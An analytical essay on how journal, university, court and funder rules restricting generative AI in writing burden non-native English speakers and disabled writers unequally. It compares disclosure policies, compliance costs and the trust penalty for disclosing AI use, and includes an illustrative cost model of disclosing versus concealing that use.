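# Equity effects of institutional rules restricting generative AI in writing

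## What the rules require and why their burden can be unequal

Generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write text on request. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, journals, universities, courts and grant agencies have had to decide how writers may use them. Some ban the tools entirely or in part, some allow them if the writer discloses their use, and some require only that the finished text be true. The rules are still changing. *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (PLOS Medicine Staff Editors, 2026) set out a new version of that journal's rules on 2 December 2026.

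These rules raise a question of equity because the people they cover differ. A scientist may be writing in English as a second language, a disabled student may depend on software to write at all, and a party to a lawsuit may have no lawyer. Some people also obey a rule while their competitors ignore it.

### What the software does for a writer

The definition of AI in Columbia Law School's *AI Policy*, in force since 1 August 2026, covers any tool that can brainstorm, write, edit, translate or restructure language, including the AI features in Grammarly and Microsoft Copilot. The help these tools offer ranges from fixing spelling and grammar to writing a whole piece from a one-line instruction. In between, they can rephrase a clumsy sentence, change the tone, reorder a paragraph, suggest an outline or summarise the literature.

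Most arguments about the rules depend on the distinction between AI-edited text, which a person wrote and an AI then corrected, polished or translated, and AI-generated text, which an AI mainly composed. The two categories overlap. Taubenheim's *From Language Barrier to AI Bias* describes how a research integrity consultant whose first language is German drafts in their own words, then uses ChatGPT or Perplexity as a "second reader" for grammar, clarity and flow. But Taubenheim also had Perplexity outline the article and ChatGPT help formulate the thoughts in it. Translation is the hardest case to classify because the AI chooses every English word in sentences the person composed.

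### Three kinds of rule

A prohibition rule forbids some or all use of generative AI in writing. The strictest recent examples come from Chinese journals. *多家期刊拒绝人工智能参与撰写稿件，润色也不行* (钟, 2026; roughly, "Several journals refuse manuscripts written with AI, polishing included") reports that in October 2026 the editors of *Wutaishan Research* announced that they would reject any manuscript that AI had generated, rewritten, polished or translated, and might refuse the author's later work as well. Other journals allow AI for editing but not for drafting. Goettingen Journal of International Law's *We've Updated Our Article Guidelines* (2025) lets authors use AI for language editing, citation management and outlining, but not to draft any of the substance.

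Columbia Law School lets students use AI to improve the clarity, phrasing and tone of their written work. They may not write a paper in another language, run it through a translation tool and submit the English version as their own original writing. In examinations, every word must come from the student, with no AI help even for translation. Individual instructors can change these defaults. The default rules therefore allow a good deal of help for a student who drafts in rough English, but not the translation that would most help a student who thinks best in Korean.

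A disclosure rule lets writers use AI but requires them to say so. Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, gives authors a template statement in its *Generative AI policies for journals* (2026), in which they name the tool, give the reason for using it, and affirm that they reviewed the output and take full responsibility. The statement appears in the published article. Elsevier exempts basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, as well as specialist assistive technology that disabled people use solely for accessibility. Authors must declare AI translation and any substantive change that an AI makes to sentence structure.

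An accuracy rule makes writers responsible for their content, whatever tool produced it. The server arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, now suspends authors for a year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Such evidence includes invented references and stray comments that the model addressed to its user. After the suspension, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept each of the author's papers before arXiv will take it, according to the statement reproduced by FlowingData (2026). Courts have similar rules. In Gray County, Texas, for example, a human with a Texas law licence must verify anything an AI contributed to a filing (UNC Law Library, *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court*, 2026).

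Few institutions use only one kind of rule. Besides its disclosure form, Elsevier requires authors to check every reference and bars them from generating sections without making a genuine contribution. Columbia Law School forbids some uses, requires disclosure of the rest and holds students responsible for all of it. These combinations matter for equity because each kind of rule places a different burden on writers.

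### The reasons institutions give

Authorship is the most common reason given for these rules. In 2026, more than thirty international relations journals signed a pledge called IA over AI (2026), short for "Intellectual Authorship over Artificial Intelligence". The editors write, "We value human intellectual labour over artificial intelligence". Authors get credit for their work and also take the blame for it, and Elsevier argues that only a human can take the blame. Universities have a similar concern, because a grade is supposed to certify what a student can do. Columbia Law School adds that English communication is one of the skills it teaches and assesses.

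The *European Journal of International Law* has tried to turn the authorship reason into a test. Its July 2026 policy requires the author's intellectual contribution to clearly outweigh the AI's, and an author fails if a human who contributed as much as the AI would have earned co-authorship. Akira Kato, in *EJIL: Talk!*'s *Generating the New World* (2026), doubts that anyone can apply this test. Legal scholars do not agree on when a human research assistant deserves co-authorship, and an outsider who did not see the research is badly placed to judge. Kato thinks such an unclear requirement is too heavy a burden when combined with a duty of disclosure and the threat of severe sanctions. This objection to vagueness seems right, but it would not apply to a clearer rule with the same purpose.

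The authorship reason involves a disagreement about whether wording is part of the thinking in a text. *Qingnian Xuebao* ("Youth Journal"), another of the Chinese journals that refuse even AI-polished manuscripts, justified its ban on the ground that a view cannot be separated from the words that express it. Elsevier's editors evidently think it often can, since they allow AI to improve the language of an argument that remains the author's. If wording is mostly separate from thinking, a ban on AI editing burdens non-native English writers heavily and protects very little, but if wording is part of thinking, the ban at least protects something real.

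Accuracy is the least controversial reason for these rules. Language models sometimes invent sources, and Columbia University's *Generative AI Policy* warns researchers about citations to non-existent papers by non-existent authors. The editors of *Wutaishan Research* complained about altered quotations and made-up historical facts. arXiv reasons that authors who leave such errors in have shown that they did not check, so "we can't trust anything in the paper."

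Rules are also meant to keep competition fair and limit the workload of the people who read submissions, two aims that are hard to separate. NIH (2025), the US government's main funder of medical research, cited both when it capped each investigator at six applications a year, after AI tools had let some submit more than 40 in a single round. CERN Courier (2026) reported that arXiv tightened its penalties in response to a growing number of AI-generated submissions. Editors, reviewers and judges have limited time, and a text produced in a minute can take an afternoon to check, so honest applicants get slower and more careless decisions.

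Disclosure rules exist because readers need to know how a text was produced in order to judge it. In *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, Leung (2026) argues on behalf of the publisher JMIR that authors should report AI tools as rigorously as any other research instrument. At Columbia Law School, disclosure is partly meant to help instructors give better feedback by letting them see how students use AI.

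These reasons are all genuine, which is part of why the equity question is difficult. A rule with a good purpose can still place most of its burden on people who did nothing to cause the problem.

### Four ways a rule can cost people different amounts

For these rules, equity concerns the burden they place on the people who must follow them. The same rule can burden people unequally if they start from different positions. A ban on AI grammar correction barely affects a fluent writer, but it is a much greater burden on someone who would have to pay an editor or spend a week revising without the tool.

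Compliance cost is the time and money spent, and the help given up, to obey a rule. Some of that time goes to finding out what the rule is. Heaton (2026), in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, reported for Oxford University Press that 74% of researchers in a recent survey were unclear about when to disclose AI use. Columbia University gives its students inconsistent guidance. Its summary page, *Generative AI*, prohibits AI in an assignment unless the instructor has clearly permitted it. The full policy has no such default and tells students to ask if the instructor has not prohibited AI.

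The disclosure penalty is the loss of trust, credit or ratings that follows from stating that AI was used. Whatever its size, it will affect some authors more than others. Elsevier's threshold requires authors to declare in print that they used AI to rebuild sentences, but not that they used it to fix a few commas. Researchers who write in their second language will have to make this declaration more often, some of them with every paper.

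People who follow the rules can still be accused of breaking them when a teacher, editor or piece of detection software mistakes their writing for a machine's. This risk can also differ between groups, if the features that arouse suspicion are more common in some honest writers' prose than in others'.

Finally, people who follow the rules lose out when others do not. *Qingnian Xuebao*'s editors wrote that most of the manuscripts with traces of AI had arrived without any statement to that effect, and that they could not reliably screen for AI even in articles they had already published. Under these conditions, a ban restricts only the authors who choose to comply, and those who give up AI polishing compete for the same pages with authors who kept it.

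Accuracy rules largely avoid two of these problems. An editor can check whether a reference exists without guessing how the text was written, and the writer doesn't have to disclose any use of AI. Complying still takes time, and complying with the Gray County order requires a lawyer.

### The starting positions without AI

The rules' requirements matter more because writers start from unequal positions. The best evidence of this inequality is *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023), which reports a survey of 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities: Bangladeshi, Bolivian, British, Japanese, Nepali, Nigerian, Spanish and Ukrainian. All had published at least one first-authored paper in English. The researchers grouped the nationalities by national income and the country's general level of English, and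 asked about actual work, such as how long the respondent's latest paper had taken to write. They ran the survey between June and October 2021, a year before ChatGPT, so the answers describe the gap before generative AI could narrow it.

| Measure | Moderate-English countries | Low-English countries | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read an English paper | 46.6% | 90.8% | baseline |
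| Extra time to write an English paper | 50.6% | 29.8% | baseline |
| Have had a paper rejected because of the English | 38.1% | 35.9% | 14.4% |
| Often or always told to improve the English in revision | 42.5% | 42.6% | 3.4% |

The figures for time and rejection compare researchers who had published only one English paper, most of whom were early in their careers. For a doctoral student, the extra reading alone can take 19 working days a year. The last row shows the largest relative gap, with non-native speakers asked to fix their English 12.5 times as often as native speakers.

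Amano and colleagues checked whether the non-native speakers were slower regardless of language by asking respondents how long the same paper would have taken in their first language. On that measure, non-native speakers needed less time than native speakers, though people may underestimate the time needed for work they never had to do. The rejection figures are also uncertain because they record what authors believed about why a journal turned them down. On the other hand, the survey reached only active researchers who had already published in English. It missed those whom the language barrier had driven away, which is one reason the team think their estimates are too low. The writing gap also disappears among experienced researchers, which the team suspect reflects survivorship rather than improvement.

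Differences in money make the burden more unequal. Spanish, Bolivian and Ukrainian researchers tended to ask someone to check their English as a favour, while Japanese researchers tended to pay a professional service. Researchers from Nepal and Bangladesh did neither for most of their papers, presumably because they lacked the funds.

*Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2025) is a second analysis of the same 908 people, this time of how much they had published. The regression coefficients work out to about a third fewer English papers for non-native speakers than for native speakers, at an average career length and with income, gender and discipline held constant. When the team also counted papers in other languages, researchers from countries with low English proficiency had published about as much as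 native speakers, and those from countries with moderate proficiency had published more. A regression cannot prove that English caused the difference, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that non-native speakers had less to report.

The 2023 team concluded that journals and universities should allow appropriate use of AI for English proofreading, because it is free or cheap and does the work of a paid editor. If that is right, a ban on AI editing would leave a Nepali ecologist without an editor, as she was when surveyed.

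### The argument that restriction serves equity

People who care about the same inequalities can also support restrictions. Good AI tools cost money, and wealthy universities buy them for their staff. Elsevier advises its reviewers to prefer paid or enterprise tools because free ones often keep what users type into them. If everyone may use AI, the advantage goes to whoever has the best version and the most practice with it. Yeshiva University lists equitable access to AI tools among the aims of its undergraduate policy, which suggests that access is not already equal. People who write without AI, whether because they can't afford it or because they object to it, do better when nobody else may use it either.

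Some editors restrict AI to protect non-native voices. Many contributors to the *European Review of Books* are not native English speakers, and its editors say in *AI & writing for the ERB* that they love the traces of Greek, Ukrainian or Latvian in their contributors' English. Extensive AI writing would remove these traces. Taubenheim, who generally favours AI help, shares the concern, since models trained mostly on Western English may push everybody toward one standard style. Columbia Law School's translation ban can also be read this way, because a student who never has to write legal English may graduate without being able to.

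These arguments are strongest against AI-generated text, since an unscrupulous applicant with a subscription can produce forty grant applications. They are much weaker against AI editing. Human editing is the expensive form of language help. Richer researchers in the 2021 survey were already paying for it, and a journal that bans AI polishing still allows it for anyone who can afford it. Even the *European Review of Books* accepts AI grammar checks, and AI support with translation so long as a human writes the published version. Its liking for prose that shows a writer's accent is also not widely shared, and a young scientist whose reviewers keep objecting to the English can hardly risk leaving signs of one in a paper.

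Protection also requires enforcement. A ban that editors cannot police does not help writers who work without AI, because they still compete with rivals who use it and now cannot match them without breaking the rule. Some restrictions avoid this problem. The NIH can enforce its six-application cap without knowing who or what wrote the applications, so the cap protects investigators who submit one careful proposal and gives nobody a reason to scrutinise the prose.

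## What it costs an author to comply with journal rules

Most large journal publishers have adopted disclosure rules for generative AI, and complying with them takes more work than it sounds. Suppose an author writes a paper in English, a second language, and asks ChatGPT to smooth the prose before submission. The author then has to find the journal's policy, decide whether this use counts, write a statement, put it in the right place, and keep evidence in case an editor asks for it.

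### Finding the policy

Journals' AI rules change, so what an author learned last year may now be wrong. In July 2025, Springer Nature's policy *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* exempted "AI assisted copy editing" from declaration. In March 2026, the publisher's *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* still exempted edits to readability, grammar or formatting. In the current version, *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers*, the publisher tells authors to declare AI copy editing, so an author who relies on the old exemption breaks the rule without knowing it.

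*Science* has moved in the other direction. In January 2023 its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, wrote that authors could not use AI-generated text. The journal replaced that ban with a disclosure rule the same year, as Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* reported, and has since adopted separate rules for each use. An author who searches for these rules will find guides that disagree. Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, from a company that sells manuscript checks, lists the model's name and version as required in a declaration. BioRender, which makes scientific illustration software, tells authors to include their full prompts as well, a requirement that seems to date from the 2023 revision.

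The Southern African Regional Universities Association (SARUA) warns in *New publication guidelines and AI disclosure* that the rules can also differ between journals from the same publisher, including Elsevier. If three journals reject a paper before a fourth accepts it, the author therefore has to look up the rules four times, and each search takes longer for someone reading in a second language.

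### Deciding whether the use counts

Elsevier distinguishes basic grammar checks from substantive changes to sentence structure. Springer Nature's distinction is less clear. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sorts AI uses into green, amber and red. Polishing language with a language model is green, and the publisher only recommends disclosing it. "Extensive copy editing" is amber, and the publisher expects disclosure. But the guidance page has authors declare AI copy editing without distinguishing extensive from light. An author who asked ChatGPT to smooth a paper can't tell whether a declaration is compulsory, and a cautious author will make one.

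*Science* has the most useful exemption of the big journals, since it covers editing for clarity as well as grammar. But according to Manusights, its general editorial policies still ask authors to mention in the cover letter any AI that helped with writing or presentation. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, offers no exemption. Its *Use of AI by Authors* asks authors to disclose whether they used AI-assisted technologies in producing the work and to describe how.

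By contrast, the *OLH Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) of the Open Library of Humanities, a non-profit publisher of 34 journals, does not require authors to declare AI help with grammar and concise phrasing. They must declare AI that formed part of their research method or whose output they quote.

| Publisher | Is grammar correction exempt? | AI translation of the author's own text | What undisclosed use can lead to |
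|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | Yes | Declare | No stated penalty |
| Springer Nature | Unclear | No separate rule, so the general duty to declare applies | Ordinary research-integrity procedures |
| *Science* | Yes, with editing for clarity | Declare in the acknowledgments | Editors may decline the manuscript |
| ICMJE | No | No separate rule, so the general duty to declare applies | Corrective action, and in some circumstances a finding of misconduct |
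| Open Library of Humanities | Yes, with concise phrasing | No declaration | An investigation, if AI seems to have produced the argument or most of the text |

Other publishers go further than these five. The linguistics publisher John Benjamins warns in its *AI Policy* (2026) that failure to disclose may be grounds for rejection. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* requires authors to declare even language editing, and says the society may retract a published article if it later discovers AI use. In principle, an author who forgot to declare language editing could have the article retracted.

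### Why the line between correcting and rewriting is unequal

A second-language author might write, "Regarding the sending of the children to school by families, it was observed a decrease in the villages of high grain price." A grammar checker can repair the verb and the articles, but the corrected sentence would still be tiring to read, and a reviewer facing ten pages of such sentences would ask for better English. The reviewer wants something like "Families sent fewer children to school in villages where grain was expensive", which has a new subject, verb and word order.

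Fluent writers typically make small errors, such as a missing comma or a wrong preposition, and nearly every publisher exempts AI corrections of these from its rules. Second-language writers need whole sentences rewritten. *Science* probably allows AI to do this as editing for clarity, Elsevier requires authors to declare it, and the Modern Humanities Research Association (MHRA), a British scholarly publisher, forbids it. The *MHRA AI Policy for Authors and Peer Reviewers* accepts AI checks for spelling and grammar but lists having AI "rewrite passages and suggest improvements" among unacceptable uses.

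*Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from the publishers' trade association STM, makes the same distinction. It lists nine activities and leaves each publisher to decide which ones authors must declare. Fixing grammar in text that humans mostly wrote counts as refinement. Using AI to "significantly expand on or rewrite text" counts as writing or drafting, as does producing text from a prompt. So an author who uses AI to rewrite a badly written draft of entirely their own ideas can be put in the same class as someone who typed a one-line instruction.

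Several publishers also ask these authors to have a person check the AI's work. Elsevier wants someone who knows both languages and the science to check any AI translation. John Benjamins advises that a highly proficient user of the language read the manuscript, because AI can shift the meaning in ways a less proficient author won't notice. MHRA requires at least one native English speaker to read any draft made with an AI translation tool. The worry is reasonable, because a reviewer who cannot read the Korean original cannot tell when the English says something slightly different. But it justifies a check on accuracy, which a printed declaration doesn't provide. Requiring a human check also assumes that the author has a bilingual colleague or the money to hire someone.

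Elsevier's exemption for specialist assistive technology has a similar gap. A dyslexic author who uses ordinary ChatGPT to make sentences clearer may not qualify, although they have the same need as an author who uses specialist software, and ChatGPT is much easier to get.

The Open Library of Humanities adopted its more lenient position after consulting its editors. *AI Policy Editorial Consultation Report* (Everett, 2026) describes two rounds of consultation during 2025. Of the 34 journals, 9 answered the first and 6 the second. One editor objected that authors use AI so constantly that declaring each use would soon be like reporting every Google search. Another wanted every author to declare that they had used no AI. A third journal hoped to attract more authors from the Global South and asked how the policy would apply to translation. The publisher decided not to require authors to declare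 translation, since a translated paper goes through the same peer review as any other and nobody can reliably detect how the author translated it.

Everett, the managing editor, adds in *The Making of OLH's AI Policy* (2026) that rejecting otherwise rigorous work because a disabled author or a non-native speaker used AI to help with the writing could plausibly amount to discrimination. So few journals replied to the consultation that it is weak evidence of what humanities editors in general think. But it shows that the publisher considered the burden on these authors before writing the rule, and no other policy compared here has a comparable record.

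### Wording, placement and evidence

Once an author has decided to declare AI use, Elsevier's template is the easiest to use, and the statement goes in its own section immediately before the references. ICMJE asks for a description in both the cover letter and the manuscript. *Science* asks for a note in the cover letter and a declaration in the acknowledgments. The Open Library of Humanities asks for a headed statement in the manuscript and a matching entry in the submission system for the uses it requires authors to declare. Its sample statement includes the model's version, the date and the prompts. Springer Nature asks authors in one passage of its guidance page to report AI used for preparing a manuscript in an AI Use Declaration at the end of the paper, and in another to report any use of a language model in the Methods section. It also asks for tool versions, usage dates and prompts.

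An author who used AI once can easily record the prompts, but one who used it to smooth each paragraph over four months may have hundreds. Elsevier recommends keeping a separate record of the tool, the model and how the author used it, which may include logs, saved prompts and outputs, and tracked changes or annotated drafts. Editors may ask to see this record. Authors who leave it until submission will struggle, because people are poor at remembering which parts of a text they wrote themselves and which came from AI. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which participants often misidentified which sentences were their own a week after writing with an AI.

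Record-keeping grows with every use of generative AI, so authors who rely on it for ordinary sentences have the most to record, while fluent authors who use only a spellchecker keep no records.

### Two authors, one paper

Complying with the rules above mostly takes minutes. Where a journal forbids AI rewriting, the cost is an editor's fee. Suppose two authors submit equally good 6,000-word papers to a journal with MHRA's rules, which permit a grammar check but no AI rewriting. The first author is fluent in English. The second knows enough English for research but isn't fluent, and hires a human editor to do the rewriting that the journal won't let AI do.

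The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- The fluent author takes 40 hours to write up the paper. This is a round number with no survey behind it.
- The second author takes 30% to 51% longer, the range that Amano and colleagues found for non-native researchers early in their careers. That is 52 to 60 hours.
- Each author spends half an hour on the policy.
- Choosing an editor, uploading the file and answering queries takes an hour. Checking the edits takes four hours, at 1,500 words an hour.
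- The lower price is Editage's advertised starting rate of $0.0425 a word, which comes to $255.
- The higher price is that of Enago, another editing company, for substantive editing: $252 for 3,000 words with delivery in six days. Enago quotes individually above 5,100 words, so the $504 here simply doubles the listed price.
- There is one round of editing, with no discounts, bank charges or fresh edit after peer review.

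The last column of the table shows the second author at a journal that permits AI rewriting with a declaration. It assumes a free AI tool that edits as well as the human editor, the same four hours of checking, and ten minutes to write the declaration.

| | Fluent author | Second author, human editor | Second author, AI editing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the paper | 40 hours | 52–60 hours | 52–60 hours |
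| Policy, editor and statement | 0.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 0.7 hours |
| Checking the edits | none | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Total time | 40.5 hours | 57–66 hours | 57–65 hours |
| Money | $0 | $255–$504 | $0 |

Most of the gap in hours, 17 to 25 hours, is unrelated to the rule and comes mainly from writing in a second language. The restriction itself adds less than an hour of work, but it accounts for the entire editing bill. The upper figure for that bill is fairer, because an entry-level edit may not include the restructuring the author needs. Faster editing costs more, and at Enago's three-day rate for substantive editing, the same paper would cost $660.

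The table probably understates what the ban costs, since an author allowed to use AI would use it while drafting and save some of those 12 to 20 extra writing hours, though how many cannot be estimated from prices alone. The assumption that free AI matches a paid editor tends to overstate the cost. Authors whose universities pay for editing avoid the monetary cost, but those who pay personally bear it again with every paper.

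### Should a human editor count differently?

Springer Nature sells authors a human editing service, *English Language Editing*, whose premium level goes well beyond grammar to improve style and flow between sentences. Under the publisher's AI guidance, an author who gets that improvement from Claude should declare it, but the guidance doesn't include an equivalent provision for authors who buy the service.

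STM notes that publishers often have guidelines for declaring human assistance, including professional language editing, and Elsevier wants authors to make clear any tools or sources they used, "AI-based or otherwise". But Elsevier's requirement for a titled section with set wording, and its recommendation to archive drafts, apply only to AI. Thanking an editor in the acknowledgments is an old courtesy, and few readers would think less of a paper for it.

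One argument for treating AI editing differently from human editing is that AI makes errors an editor wouldn't, such as altering a claim or inserting a reference that does not exist. This is a good reason to make authors check the result, which all of these publishers already require. But a human editor outside the field can also change a technical claim without noticing, and publishers leave the author to catch it.

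A better argument is that AI can do more of the writing than an editor will. An editor working at eight cents a word will not write the discussion section, while an AI will do it for one more prompt, and readers can't tell polishing from drafting. Disclosure is meant to tell them which it was, but it relies on the author's own account. One of the academics interviewed for the DAISY study pointed out that a statement such as "used to improve grammar" could mask much more substantial involvement. An author who had AI draft the discussion can write the same line as one who used it for grammar, so readers learn little from it.

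Treating AI differently from human language editors therefore seems justified for drafting, which language editors don't ordinarily do, but not for language editing of the same depth. A publisher that believes readers need to know when sentences have been rewritten should want this disclosed whether a person or an AI rewrote them. Otherwise, it could exempt both, as the Open Library of Humanities in effect does for AI.

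### What authors say is hard

The best evidence on what disclosing is like comes from the DAISY study, by researchers at University College London and the CYENS Centre of Excellence in Cyprus. They built a web form that asks authors which of six activities AI helped with, from brainstorming to proofreading, and how much, then generates a statement they can edit. To design it, Ahmetoglu and colleagues reviewed the policies of 11 publishers and ran four sessions with 11 academics, eight of whom had never written a disclosure statement.

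Those academics had trouble even before they had to word a disclosure. A professor of sports and health had used AI to improve language and said "it would never cross my mind to declare that". Later in the session the same professor remembered asking AI for catchy titles. A mathematician saw no point in disclosure, since nobody could catch people who stayed silent. Others worried about how readers would react to the statement, and planned to keep it vague or to mention only substantial use. Several wanted a clear threshold for disclosure, and most of those outside human-computer interaction wanted a quick way to disclose near the point of submission.

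The team then tested the form on 31 academics recruited through LinkedIn and campus flyers. Each picked a paper they had helped write, wrote a disclosure statement unaided, and then used DAISY. The researchers scored every statement for six elements: the tool, its version, where in the paper the authors used it, for what purpose, how much, and whether they accepted responsibility.

Unaided statements contained 1.9 of the six elements on average, and those written with the form contained 4.4. Some of that gain comes from the study's design, since the form prompts for the elements being scored and everyone used it second. Authors can evidently know roughly what a publisher wants and still leave most of it out. Participants had just read a definition that listed five of the six elements when they wrote their unaided statements, but only 16% included the line accepting responsibility.

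The researchers estimate that the form takes 5 to 10 minutes. Authors rated their comfort with submitting the statement at 6.7 out of 10 when they wrote it unaided and 8.0 with an edited DAISY statement, though the differences were not statistically significant. Fifteen of the 31 authors preferred the edited version and nine preferred their own. Some disliked the generated prose ("It sounds like a robot"), and one feared that reviewers would read meanings into a word like "few".

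The form also made one participant realise that their translation tool and advanced grammar checker might count as AI assistance. That is a success for transparency, but it means a disclosure the author had not expected to make. Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe their participants by field, country and career stage but not by first language, so the study cannot show whether the form helps second-language writers more or less than others.

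### Would one form for every journal help?

A group of research organisations is trying to replace journals' differing rules on AI disclosure with a single standard. STM's *AI disclosure in research* lists the backers as STM, the Committee on Publication Ethics, the International Science Council and the Global Young Academy. They ran a first consultation in January and February 2026, held sessions on the subject at the World Conference on Research Integrity in Vancouver in May, and opened a second consultation in July. A third will cover a full draft, and SARUA's *Searching for a common global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research* expects the final version early in 2027.

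Researchers have struggled to agree on what AI use authors should disclose. *As researchers aim for universal AI disclosure guidelines* (Jones, 2026) links to a report for *Science* on the Vancouver meeting, where the organisers presented a proposal that researchers should disclose AI idea generation even when they used none of the ideas. Dozens of attendees stood under the "strongly disagree" sign and a few under "strongly agree". Adya Misra told Jones that readers need only know that AI was used and that the authors take responsibility.

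The July proposal is more moderate. In *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*, Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026) suggest that authors disclose AI use if it "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise has a substantive influence on the research or its reporting. The test is whether a peer in the discipline would reasonably need to know about the use to understand or assess the work. Spellchecking, grammar correction, polishing and formatting generally fall below this threshold. Authors whose use is above it would describe that use with a list of 18 categories, including translation and "editing or rewriting".

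If every journal adopted this, it would remove most of the work of finding a policy and wording a statement, and an author could reuse the same statement at another journal after a rejection. It would also exempt polishing, which Springer Nature now has authors declare. The International Science Council's *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research* (2026) includes plans for versions in the six UN languages and further translations, which matters to people who now read these rules in English.

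Authors would still find it hard to decide whether a use counts, and two clauses in the draft could bring second-language writers back under the disclosure requirement. Under the draft, authors should consider the cumulative effect of repeated uses "even when each individual use seems minor", and should disclose when in doubt. Someone who has AI smooth every paragraph would have many minor uses and much doubt about whether they count. The draft also gives translation a category without settling whether it meets the threshold. Weaver and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers, for instance, may regard AI language editing as substantive where other fields treat it as routine.

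Two of the options under consultation would add work. One is a mandatory declaration from all authors, including those who used no AI worth reporting. Weaver and colleagues note that this could place a disproportionate burden on authors, reviewers and publishers. It has some merit for equity, though, because fluent authors would also have to fill in the section, so its presence would no longer single anyone out. The other option is a record of how humans verified the AI's output. The most rigorous sample wording has at least two authors review all AI-generated content, which a sole author cannot do.

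Weaver and colleagues write that the standard should not be harder to follow for researchers with less institutional support. A short form that firmly exempts language help, however extensive, would meet that aim. The current draft does not go that far, and no reporting standard could remove the cost of hiring an editor at a journal that forbids AI rewriting.

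## What disclosure costs the person who discloses

A disclosure statement takes a few minutes to write, but its effect on readers can last much longer. People who learn that someone used AI tend to trust that person less and see them as less capable. This penalty matters most to second-language authors, who have to disclose more often.

### How much trust people lose

Two University of Arizona professors ran the most extensive experiments. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements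 disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

Schilke and Reimann think trust falls because people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work done with AI looks less legitimate. Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output, which is roughly what a second-language author tells a journal. Schilke and Reimann also found that it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so authors can't count on readers to excuse a statement that the journal required. Evaluators who liked technology and thought AI accurate reacted less strongly but still trusted the discloser less. Trust dropped furthest when a third party exposed the AI use, for example after running a detector.

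Reif, Larrick and Soll, a separate group at Duke University, studied competence rather than trust. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), they ran four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. Those who used AI at work expected others to think them less competent and less motivated, and others did. In the poster *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), the same team reported that evaluators rated AI users as lazier than employees who had help from other sources or no help. In a hiring task with real incentives, people who did not use AI hired AI users less often.

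According to the Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, people judge AI users more harshly than those who ask a colleague for help. If readers of papers react the same way, an author who can afford a human language editor avoids both declaring AI use and the stigma attached to it.

In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) had 786 people rate short essays and stories that others had written alone, with ChatGPT as an editor, or with ChatGPT drafting. They told about half the raters how each text had been written. Disclosure lowered ratings most clearly when ChatGPT had done the drafting. It also often made raters disagree more about the same text, so a discloser's rating depended more on who read it. Raters who were confident in their own writing penalized disclosed AI use more than less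 confident raters did, which is a concern for people whose reviewers are fluent senior academics.

None of these experiments had journal reviewers assess a scientific paper, and the trust studies come from a few rich countries. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews evidence from American, Dutch and British samples and notes that disclosure in advertising had both positive and negative effects.

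### When silence is the cheaper choice

A writer who has used AI can disclose it or keep quiet. Let d be the cost of disclosing, e the cost if someone else exposes the writer, and q the chance of exposure. Disclosing costs d for certain. Concealing costs e with probability q and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is q × e. For a writer who considers only these costs, concealment pays when

q × e < d, which is the same as q < d / e.

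A writer loses more from exposure than from disclosure, so d / e, the loss from disclosure divided by the loss from exposure, is less than one. Disclosure is the better choice when the chance of exposure is above that ratio. Suppose a writer loses 18 units of trust by disclosing and 36 by being exposed. Concealment then has the smaller expected loss as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. If exposure also leads to a retraction and the total loss is 180 units, the threshold falls to 10%.

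Readers appear unlikely to notice undisclosed AI use. In two experiments that the University of Michigan reported, with more than 1,300 American participants, people penalised messages that they knew an AI had written, but most people who knew nothing about the source did not consider AI. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 readers with machine-learning expertise could not reliably tell which abstracts an AI had written or edited, though they were confident in their guesses. Writers therefore have little incentive to disclose, and a mathematician in the DAISY study saw no point in doing so.

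Writers can also do without AI, but those who need more help lose more by doing so. The table compares the three choices for six writers, using invented numbers in arbitrary units.

| Writer | Do without AI | Disclose (d) | Conceal (q × e) | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent author | 4 | 15 | 10% × 60 = 6 | Do without AI |
| Second-language author | 30 | 15 | 10% × 60 = 6 | Conceal |
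| Second-language author whose prose attracts suspicion | 30 | 15 | 30% × 60 = 18 | Disclose |
| Second-language author who attracts suspicion and has harsher readers | 30 | 25 | 30% × 60 = 18 | Conceal |
| Second-language student whose visa depends on the degree | 30 | 15 | 10% × 200 = 20 | Disclose |
| Second-language author at a journal that hides the statement from reviewers | 30 | 2 | 10% × 60 = 6 | Disclose |

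The fluent author complies at a cost of 4 and faces no dilemma. The second-language author in the next row has a cost of 15 if she discloses her AI use and an expected cost of 6 if she hides it, so honesty costs her 9 units more on every paper. The calculation leaves out conscience. Many people will disclose because they think they should, and they will bear the extra cost.

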